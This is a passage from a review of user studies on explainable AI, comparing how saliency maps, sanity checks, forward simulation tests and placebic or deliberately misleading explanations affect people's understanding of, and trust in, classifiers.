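A defender of prediction tests can reply that prediction is a minimum requirement. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* that people who understand a system better should be able to predict its output. If a display doesn't help people predict the output, it is hard to argue that it taught them how the model behaves. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the display will help people in practice, because they may not use what they have learned when they are busy with something else.

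Prediction tests can also reveal when a display has nothing to do with the model. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, describes a study by Colin and colleagues in which some participants saw maps unrelated to the AI. These participants predicted the AI's output less well than people who saw no maps. A questionnaire would not reveal that the maps were unrelated if they looked convincing.

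However, the minimum applies only to claims about behaviour. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) cite Zachary Lipton's point that simulation is a reasonable measure only when the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. For larger models, researchers can ask easier questions, such as which features the model uses or whether raising one of them would raise the prediction. A reader might also learn something true about a model's internals that does not help with prediction. For example, someone who learns from an attribution graph that the answer "Austin" passed through a representation of Texas could probably have predicted "Austin" already, so a failed prediction test would not count against the graph.

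How much the proxy-task objection matters therefore depends on who is reading the explanation. An auditor who spends a day studying a model's features is much like the participants who had to predict the AI's decisions, while a doctor who glances at a heatmap between patients is closer to those who could simply accept the recommendation.

### Preferring a model that comes with explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of explanation for image classifiers on 950 online workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to a prediction. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and displays the evidence for each class as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers that compare parts of the image with parts of training photographs and display the matches. Many of the studies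 used bird photographs without species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 72 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they could hardly tell correct predictions from incorrect ones (d′ of about 0.15). The best result on birds was with ProtoPNet, where they accepted 73 per cent of the correct predictions and 54 per cent of the incorrect ones (d′ of about 0.53).

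In a harder task, people saw four candidate classes, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, people chose the right class 71 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, but only 34 per cent with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, the Grad-CAM figure fell to 26 per cent, so its explanations gave almost no help when people most needed it.

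Participants in the Grad-CAM and BagNet studies also had to say which class the classifier had chosen. BagNet always picks the class with the strongest heatmap, so its answer was visible on the screen. But on bird images, people identified it only 50 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong. The display was faithful by construction, so the errors came from how people read it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes looked too similar for people to tell apart.

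At the end of each study, after participants had seen their own scores, the researchers asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

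Someone who applied the last figure consistently would choose a driving model that is right 85 per cent of the time with explanations over one that is right 95 per cent of the time without them. To match the second model's accuracy, they would have to use the explanations to catch and correct two-thirds of the first model's errors without rejecting any of its correct outputs. When participants saw Grad-CAM explanations for predictions about birds, they rejected only a third of the incorrect predictions but also rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones.

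The question was hypothetical, and people may want explanations for other reasons, such as finding out afterwards what went wrong, which Kim and colleagues mention. But a stated preference for a model with explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help people spot its errors.

Confidence was no better a guide in an older experiment. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at saliency maps and said which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier, a question for which the researchers had approximate ground truth. The workers were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, and they were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. With accuracy so close to chance, most of the correct answers were probably luck, so there was little reason for confidence to differ between right and wrong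 answers. It is still worrying that people who had learned next to nothing from the maps could feel very confident.

### Ratings, performance and computed scores

Developers choosing a heatmap method can also calculate a score for each one without involving users. Kares and colleagues compared ratings, performance and calculated scores for Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, a method that traces positive influences back to the pixels and tends to highlight edges. Their 166 participants, mostly graduates in information or communication technology, each saw only one method. For each of 12 image classes, they saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class the classifier got right. They then judged which of six further images it would classify correctly.

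Kares and colleagues measured satisfaction using eight statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The average was 3.98 out of 5 for Grad-CAM and within about 0.1 of that for the other two methods. Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the groups. The 95 per cent intervals rule out a lead for Grad-CAM of more than about a third of a scale point.

Performance did differ across the three methods. With Grad-CAM, people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18.1 points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They misjudged 37 per cent of individual images with Grad-CAM and about 40 per cent with LIME; guided backpropagation fell in between and was not reliably different from either. The gaps are modest, but a developer relying on the questionnaire would have had no reason to choose Grad-CAM.

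Yet another method, guided backpropagation, came out best on four of the seven computed scores, with Grad-CAM best on two and LIME on one. Deletion and insertion are both meant to measure faithfulness, but guided backpropagation did best on deletion and Grad-CAM did best on insertion. Deletion blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first and records how far the classifier's confidence drops, while insertion restores those pixels to a blurred copy and records how far it rises. Among people who saw LIME heatmaps, better insertion scores went with worse estimates of the classifier's accuracy.

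No group worked without heatmaps, so the experiment shows only that Grad-CAM served people better than the other two methods, not that it helped them. Kares and colleagues also do not report whether more satisfied participants were more accurate. Each participant saw only one method, so they could not compare methods. In an earlier study by Khadivpour and colleagues, which Kares and colleagues cite, participants ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. Ranking may reveal differences that separate ratings miss, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice. Most of the people who judged plates of food chose the less helpful kind of explanation, even though they had used both.

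### Where ratings did track performance

One large experiment did find that people who rated explanations more highly performed better. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people to answer 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, such as their preferences or likely decisions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, such as a decision tree, a few similar cases or a table of probabilities, and an eighth group saw none. Afterwards, everyone completed a questionnaire of 30 statements about whether the explanations were understandable and useful.

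The rank correlation between questionnaire score and correct answers was 0.15. Given the sample size, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.03 to 0.26, so the two were probably linked, but weakly. If the relationship is roughly linear, in a random pair of participants the one who gave the higher rating would be more accurate about 55 per cent of the time.

The link was also absent when Silva and colleagues compared explanation formats. Explanations that described how the scenario would have to change to produce a different answer averaged 177 on the questionnaire, compared with 145 for tables of probabilities and 158 for people who received no explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so a developer who picked the highest-rated format would have had no good reason to expect more accurate answers.

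Unusually, participants in this experiment saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so they knew how well they had done when they filled in the questionnaire. This may account for the correlation between individuals, since people with high scores may think well of the explanations even if they got most answers right using common sense. In Hase and Bansal's tests, by contrast, people rated each explanation without knowing whether their prediction was right.

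In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

Feedback may explain the correlation, but so may the sample, which was large enough to detect a weak relationship, and the use of 30 statements, which measure an opinion more reliably than a single question. Silva and colleagues did not test feedback on its own. If feedback is the reason, ratings would probably be a poorer guide for people who oversee a model's internals, since they seldom find out which of their conclusions were correct. The experiment scored answers to everyday questions, and the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so it did not test whether anyone understood a model.

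In the decision task of Buçinca and colleagues, people's ratings wrongly predicted which of two kinds of explanation would serve them better, but correctly predicted that explanations would serve them better than none. People who saw either kind of explanation found the AI more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5). They also said they understood its recommendations slightly better, and they made more accurate decisions (74 against 68 per cent).

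### How often researchers measure both

Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies from the preceding five years and distinguished perceived understanding, which people report, from demonstrated understanding, which a test measures. Explanations generally raised perceived understanding, but the results for demonstrated understanding were mixed. They write that the two "often do not agree". However, their classification lists 22 studies under perceived understanding and 25 under demonstrated understanding, with only nine under both. Much of the contrast therefore comes from comparing studies with different displays and tasks, not from testing and questioning the same people.

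Later work has mostly supported the earlier findings. Kares and colleagues' 2025 comparison again found a difference in performance that ratings did not reflect, and Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment tests the question more directly by varying the correctness of the heatmaps. Developers of new heatmap methods still use ratings as evidence of quality. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The students could have given high ratings to a map that was wrong about the model.

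For *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four heatmap methods by how intuitive and useful they seemed. The paper treats the 80 resulting ranks as independent, although each person gave four of them, which makes the differences between methods look more certain than they are. It acknowledges that the study is small and preliminary.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) combines a preference question with a task that has correct answers. In each of 20 trials, 43 people saw a heatmap beside a copy of the image masked to match it, and tried to name the object. They saw the whole image only after answering, and then gave their preferences. The task measures whether people can recognise the object, not whether they have learned what the classifier relied on. With the classifier that recognised huskies by the snow, people would have little chance of naming the dog from a correct heatmap, and a much better chance from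 one that wrongly marked the dog.

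## What happens when the display itself is made less correct?

Heatmap methods differ in appearance as well as in faithfulness, so if people do better with one than another, it is hard to say which difference helped them. Baer and colleagues varied only the correctness of the explanations. They also cite three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, including one by Morrison and colleagues that used photographs of birds. Those experiments measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, so wrong explanations may have hurt performance by changing how much people relied on the AI, without affecting their understanding of it.

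In the new experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines, using heatmaps that covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the decisive stretch, depending on the group. That stretch, a peak or a valley, took up 30 of the line's 200 points. The researchers made heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlight left or right. At 55 per cent, 13 or 14 of the 30 highlighted points lay on random wobble beside the stretch. Colours, smoothness and general appearance were the same at every level, and even the fully correct heatmaps contained some noise, to resemble the output of a real attribution method.

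Prior knowledge did not help participants in this task. People can guess how a classifier will label a photograph of a husky, but they have no expectations about an unlabelled wavy line. Participants could infer little about the class from the line alone, and they could infer nothing from the heatmap alone because the position of the decisive stretch was unrelated to the class. To beat chance, they had to learn from the 20 training trials which class the highlighted shape indicated.

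### Accuracy fell towards chance

The table shows each group's score on the 20 test trials that followed, where guessing would average 50 per cent. The last column gives the number of people who could say afterwards what the AI had used to tell the classes apart.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
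| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

The average for fully correct heatmaps combines two groups of people. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored at least 80 per cent, while many of the others stayed near chance. If the other 28 were guessing, the 23 must have averaged about 92 per cent. It is unclear why so many people did poorly even with a correct heatmap.

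Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. If everyone guessed, scores over 20 trials would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the spread in these two groups was close to what luck alone would produce.

The effect of a small error remains uncertain. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85 per cent overlap than at 100, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues considered a loss of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 trials, large enough to matter. The interval includes larger losses than that as well as no loss at all, so the result does not show that slightly wrong heatmaps are harmless. Accuracy fell another 8.1 points (interval 1.9 to 14.2) when overlap dropped from 85 to 70 per cent. It fell only 1.9 points at the last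 step, where the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

They interpret this pattern as a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent overlap, below which further errors make little difference. But a steady decline would fit the data nearly as well. A straight line from 69.0 per cent accuracy at full overlap to 52.5 per cent at the lowest level passes through 58.0 per cent at 70 per cent overlap, and the observed 54.4 per cent is about one and a half standard errors below that. Accuracy at 70 per cent overlap was also within five points of guessing, so it had little room to fall. A misplaced highlight marks random wobble that favours neither class, so people who trust it end up guessing rather than making systematic mistakes.

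Even the worst heatmaps contained useful information. The highlight always covered part of the decisive stretch. A reader who knew about the displacement could have looked slightly to either side for the rest, but participants had no reason to do so.

### Ratings fell much less

After the test, 59 per cent of the people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 40 per cent of those at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent of those at 55 per cent overlap. Only 6 of the 98 people in the 70 and 55 per cent groups could name the rule. People in these two groups also had better evidence about their own understanding than most overseers get. They saw the AI's answer after each of 20 training predictions, and each group's average accuracy stayed near 50 per cent throughout.

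Some people who reported understanding the AI may have meant only that they understood the heatmap. A person who thinks "the AI looks at the coloured part" has read the display correctly and may sincerely report understanding the AI, even though the coloured part is in the wrong place.

The share of people who claimed understanding fell by about 20 percentage points when the heatmaps were poor, so the ratings did move in the right direction. That is useful to a researcher who can average the opinions of 50 people at each level of heatmap quality and compare the averages, but an overseer with one display and one opinion has nothing to compare it with.

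Readers judged completeness more harshly. Even with fully correct heatmaps, fewer than 35 per cent agreed that the explanations seemed complete. Their doubts were reasonable, because the highlight covered the whole decisive stretch but didn't show whether the AI was responding to a peak, a valley or something else.

Averaged over the four levels of correctness, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another, but none had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. At full correctness, the correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At the other levels, most were near zero, much like in the earlier made-up example of faithful and unfaithful displays.

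This analysis was exploratory, and with about 50 people at each level the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.43, and from about −0.3 to 0.3 for a correlation of zero, so the two intervals overlap. Helpfulness ratings also correlated with accuracy at 85 per cent overlap (0.25) and 55 per cent overlap (0.22). Baer and colleagues attribute these exceptions to sampling variation, which could also explain part of the pattern they do interpret.

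Part of the drop also occurs because no rating can predict luck. By a rough calculation, luck accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance in scores at full correctness, a third at 85 per cent overlap, and 70 to 80 per cent at the two lowest levels. The weak correlations at those two levels are therefore weak evidence about people's judgement. The group at 85 per cent overlap is more informative because its members differed in how much they had learned, but most of their ratings did not reflect those differences.

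Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33 for those who scored at least 80 per cent, and at −0.15 to 0.10 for the rest. This suggests that readers who have learned nothing may not notice. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers split people by the same score that the ratings were meant to predict, and the two subgroups had only 23 and 28 members.

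### Accurate predictions without the right rule

Participants also described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80 per cent of its answers with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the experiment included the line's overall trend, its variability and the position of the highlight. With fully correct heatmaps, people who knew the rule could usually apply it, as 12 of the 14 who named it scored at least 80 per cent. At 85 per cent overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named it reached that score.

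The 11 accurate predictors who didn't name the rule may have recognised the right shapes without being able to describe them. Abstract lines are hard to put into words, and the two researchers who coded the answers disagreed on 27 of the 200 before discussing them. Other participants may have learned a different rule that usually gives the same answer. A peak begins with a rise, so someone who believes the AI detects a rising line at the start of the highlight would often be right. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing people on lines where the two rules give different answers.

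Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, overestimates understanding. By that measure, 45 per cent of the people shown fully correct heatmaps understood the AI well, but the figure falls to 24 per cent if understanding also requires naming the rule. The difference matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where a rule that only happened to fit the practice examples may stop working.

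The descriptions also help separate errors in the display from errors in reading it. With fully correct heatmaps, a wrong description is the reader's mistake, or at least a failure to find the right words. At lower overlap, a participant might understand the display but learn something false from it, by accurately describing the trend under a misplaced highlight. The coders would still count that answer as wrong because the trend did not decide the class.

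### What the simulation leaves open

This experiment replaced a real model with a rule simple enough to learn in a few minutes. The researchers tested only one kind of display with one kind of error, a shifted highlight, and readers might cope better or worse with the errors of a real method.

No one knows where real methods would fall on this scale either, because their measured correctness depends on the metric. A developer can't use the drop at 70 per cent overlap to set a minimum score for a heatmap of a language model.

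The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included such a group and another that saw sham heatmaps, which marked whatever stood out in the image and had no connection with the model. They recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

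| Task | No heatmap | Sham heatmap | Best of six real methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their figures support this only weakly, since people did only slightly worse with sham heatmaps than with no explanation, and slightly better on the leaves. The advantage of real heatmaps over sham ones is much clearer, at least for the huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background and Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed this.

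### Computed scores and human performance

If faithfulness matters to readers, they should do better with methods that score higher on computed measures of it. Colin and colleagues used deletion, which measures the effect of removing the highest-scoring pixels. They found that faithfulness by this measure was weakly, and perhaps negatively, related to usefulness. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the most faithful.

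The two studies made different comparisons, so this result need not contradict the experiment with the wavy lines. Grad-CAM draws broad, smooth patches, while a plain gradient map is a scatter of fine dots. The gradient map was close to useless for the husky task and among the best for the leaf task. In an appendix, Colin and colleagues suggest that the dots made it hard to see that the husky model used the background, but suited the leaf model, which relied on veins and edges. The methods differed both in how faithful their heatmaps were and in how easily people could read them, and six methods per task are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

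Kares and colleagues also found no consistent link between heatmaps' faithfulness scores and how well people estimated a classifier's accuracy. They tested three faithfulness measures on each of three heatmap methods. Better scores went with better estimates in two of the nine combinations and with worse estimates in another two, and the other five showed no reliable relationship. The study had only 12 image classes, so a score may partly have reflected how easy a class was.

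These measures may not match what readers like, either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to produce a different output. The ratings generally correlated weakly with computed scores, and the correlations varied from one dataset to another. Combining more scores did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

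Prior knowledge is also a difficulty with photographs. Colin and colleagues dealt with part of it, as Hase and Bansal did, by choosing images so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their images showed huskies, wolves and foxes, so a person who just named the animal would score 50 per cent. But people without heatmaps averaged about 60 per cent, so they must have picked up something from the examples alone, such as the snow or grass behind the animals.

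The problem is greater in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), where 320 lay participants judged whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Many photographs showed everyday objects that participants could recognise for themselves, and they often answered correctly even when the heatmap missed the object. The heatmap's score barely predicted their accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on a varied set of photographs, and those for the other combinations of method and photographs were between −0.12 and 0.07.

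The scores measured how well a heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object, though researchers sometimes cite this result as evidence about faithfulness. If a classifier relied on the background instead of the object, a correct heatmap would have scored badly. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so "accuracy" here means how often people accepted a correct label.

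In another of their comparisons, which bears more directly on faithfulness, one group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. On the varied photographs, this group was right 72.1 per cent of the time, against 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 72.4 per cent with no heatmap. On photographs of dogs, the figures were 61.7, 60.6 and 61.7 per cent, in the same order. Grad-CAM's connection to the classifier made no detectable difference to people's accuracy on this task.

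Even a faithful heatmap may leave out what the reader needs. It can show that the model used the ears, for example, without showing which shape of ear counts as a red fox. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why no method helped with the foxes. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, although most of that evidence comes from differences between just three tasks. The heatmaps for the wavy lines left out the same kind of information, and more than half of the people shown fully correct ones scored below 80 per cent.

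## Can people tell a faithful display from an unfaithful one?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog in snow "husky" and the heatmap highlights the dog. The heatmap is right if the classifier relied on the dog and wrong if it relied on the snow, but it looks the same in both cases. A viewer can judge whether the heatmap highlights what they would expect a sensible classifier to use, but not whether this classifier used it.

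The same problem arises with text. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example for classifiers that predict from highlighted words alone. A review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The highlighting component might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then highlight "disappointed" because the predicting component reliably classifies that word as negative. A reader would see a sensible highlight and a prediction that follows from it, with no sign that "Iran" had influenced the result.

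A viewer's expectations still provide some evidence of whether a display is faithful, but how much depends on how unfaithful displays go wrong. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the classifier uses the dog and a 10 per cent chance that it uses the snow, and that the heatmap is equally likely to come from a faithful method or a faulty one. If the faulty method scatters colour at random and covers the dog 30 per cent of the time, a heatmap on the dog raises the chance that the method is faithful from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the faulty method always marks the most eye-catching object, which is the dog, the same heatmap lowers the chance to 47 per cent. If that were the only possible faulty method, a heatmap on the snow would prove that the method was faithful, although many viewers would find it less convincing.

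A viewer who knows something about the model's behaviour can do better. If they have seen a classifier label a wolf in snow a husky and a husky on grass a wolf, they have good reason to doubt a heatmap that marks only the animal. They can also compare several displays. Similar heatmaps from two models are very suspicious if one of the models has learned nothing. Otherwise the similarity may be legitimate, because two models can use the same part of a photograph and still classify it differently.

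### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned that last comparison into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers it uses to transform its input. The researchers used a trained network to draw a heatmap for a photograph, such as one of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and redrew the heatmap with the same method and photograph. They continued block by block towards the input until nothing the network had learned was left, measuring at each stage how much the new heatmap resembled the original. A heatmap that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network learned.

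In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the wrong labels, scoring above 95 per cent on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. A heatmap that shows how a network connects images with their correct labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Two methods, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient map, passed both tests. The gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised.

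Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it, and the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero. But much of the similarity remained when the researchers ignored the sign and compared only the strength of the marks. The bird was still recognisable in the heatmaps after they randomised several blocks of the network.

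For example, five pixels of a handwritten digit might have the values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, where 0 is background. Multiplying them by the random numbers −0.5, 1.2, −0.7, 0.4 and −1.1 gives 0, 0, −0.63, 0.32 and 0. The random numbers contain no information about digits, but the resulting heatmap is blank on the background and marks the pen stroke, as a person would expect.

Guided backpropagation looks sensible for another reason. Its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen in a network with a single layer of small filters. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. In an even area such as clear sky, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At the bird's outline, different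 units are active, so the gradient changes, even if the filters are random. The researchers suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks.

Viewers could easily mistake a heatmap that outlines the bird for evidence that the network recognised the bird. The 2018 experiments did not test whether they do. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye and with computed measures of similarity, and they could compare heatmaps from trained and random networks, whereas an ordinary viewer has only one heatmap.

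### What passing or failing the test means

Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but not that it describes them correctly. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and then coloured the image at random, would pass. Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps changed greatly after randomisation, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result is consistent with that claim, but many wrong heatmaps would also change greatly.

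Failing a sanity check is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Its images combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. One network learned to predict a shape, for example, and another a digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it marked the object that mattered to each network and its maps differed from those for a random network. The task may matter partly because, in a photograph of a single bird, a method that finds the relevant object and one that traces edges will mark much the same pixels.

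Another repetition, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), fits the original results better. On images, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients by setting negative values to zero as they pass back through the network.

These findings concern heatmap methods popular for image classifiers in the 2010s, so they don't show how often newer displays fail. But Kares and colleagues still included guided backpropagation in their 2025 comparison. Researchers can also apply the same idea to other displays, for instance by training an SAE on a network with random weights.

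### Looking for defective models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to use heatmaps to find faulty models. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent said they had experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale.

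One condition used a normal model, and the other four were faulty. In one faulty condition, the researchers had randomised the model's top layer, and in another they had trained the model on random labels. In a third, they gave the normal model images of breeds that were not in its training data. Participants rejected the model in all three, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom mentioned the heatmaps.

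The remaining model had learned to rely on backgrounds. In its training set, the researchers had paired each of ten dog breeds with one background, such as sand dunes for Newfoundlands and a highway for pugs. The test photographs used the same pairings, so the model's predictions were presumably right and did not reveal the problem. This model is therefore the best test of whether heatmaps help. The table shows the average ratings.

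| Heatmap method | Healthy model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the faulty model 1.5 points below the healthy one with gradient heatmaps and 1.8 points below it with SmoothGrad, but slightly above it with integrated gradients. The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models using the heatmaps, which seems too strong for the first two methods. Most participants said the faulty model's heatmaps had not highlighted what they expected, although they rejected it less firmly than the others. But nobody judged the models without heatmaps, and the photographs of dogs pasted onto strange backgrounds may have made people suspicious anyway.

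Participants could recognise wrong predictions because they knew something about dogs. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about. They would then have to rely on the heatmaps, or on how convincing the heatmaps seem.

The study tested whether people could find defective models, not whether they could find unfaithful displays. Colour on the sand dunes may mean that the model relies on the dunes, or that the heatmap is wrong. A person who expects to see the dog marked will object in either case. This may explain why people who saw integrated gradients rated even the healthy model about a point less ready for sale than people who saw the other methods. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System*, likewise found that people underestimated an image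 classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, apparently because they blamed the classifier for the explanations.

In a separate comparison without participants, Adebayo and colleagues measured how misleading a map's appearance can be. They used two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on handwritten digits, to draw gradient maps for pictures of clothes. The maps looked alike, with an average structural similarity of 0.70, where identical images score 1, but their rankings of which pixels mattered most were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of only 0.001.

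### A misleading explanation of a biased model

The people in the dog study had no reason to think that anyone was trying to deceive them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to deceive people. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether someone released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants in the United States to build a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the other two.

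They also wrote three explanations of the model as short sets of if-then rules. All three had high fidelity, meaning they matched the model's outputs 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Forty-one of the original students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Would trust the model |
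|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each. If 9.1 per cent is 1 person in 11 and 88 per cent is 8 in 9, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 0 to 41 per cent and 52 to 100 per cent. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The students were also warned that the rules described correlations, not causes.

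An explanation can match 98 per cent of a model's outputs and still be wrong about what the model uses, because facts about defendants are correlated and one set of facts can stand in for another. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case. If two measurements are always equal, a model that uses only the second will agree on every input with an explanation that mentions only the first. A person who learned the third explanation could predict the bail model's outputs almost perfectly, and so do very well in a forward simulation test, while being wrong about how it uses race and gender. They would discover the mistake only if they changed a defendant's race, left everything else the same and watched the output.

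Seeing several explanations may help. Six of the students used an interactive tool that could explain, for example, how the model made predictions for defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well this works, and the tool's explanations were faithful to the model. The students also had to think to ask about race, which is much easier when people already know that race is a likely problem.

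### Explanations with no content

An explanation can win people's trust without being cleverly misleading. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked people to let them use a photocopier first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if told the person was in a rush, and 93 per cent if told only "because I have to make copies".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in information technology used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the app's certainty. For lunch, the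 app recommended a salad, the food the mother liked least. The table gives the number of people out of the ten in each group.

| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations right | 1 | 8 | 8 |
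| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically, because each group had only ten people. At that size, the difference between 8 and 6 means little, but the gap between 2 and 8 is harder to dismiss. The choice of salad is weaker evidence than it looks, because the empty explanation included a promise that the recommendation would give the best result, and people may have followed that promise instead of the supposed reason for it.

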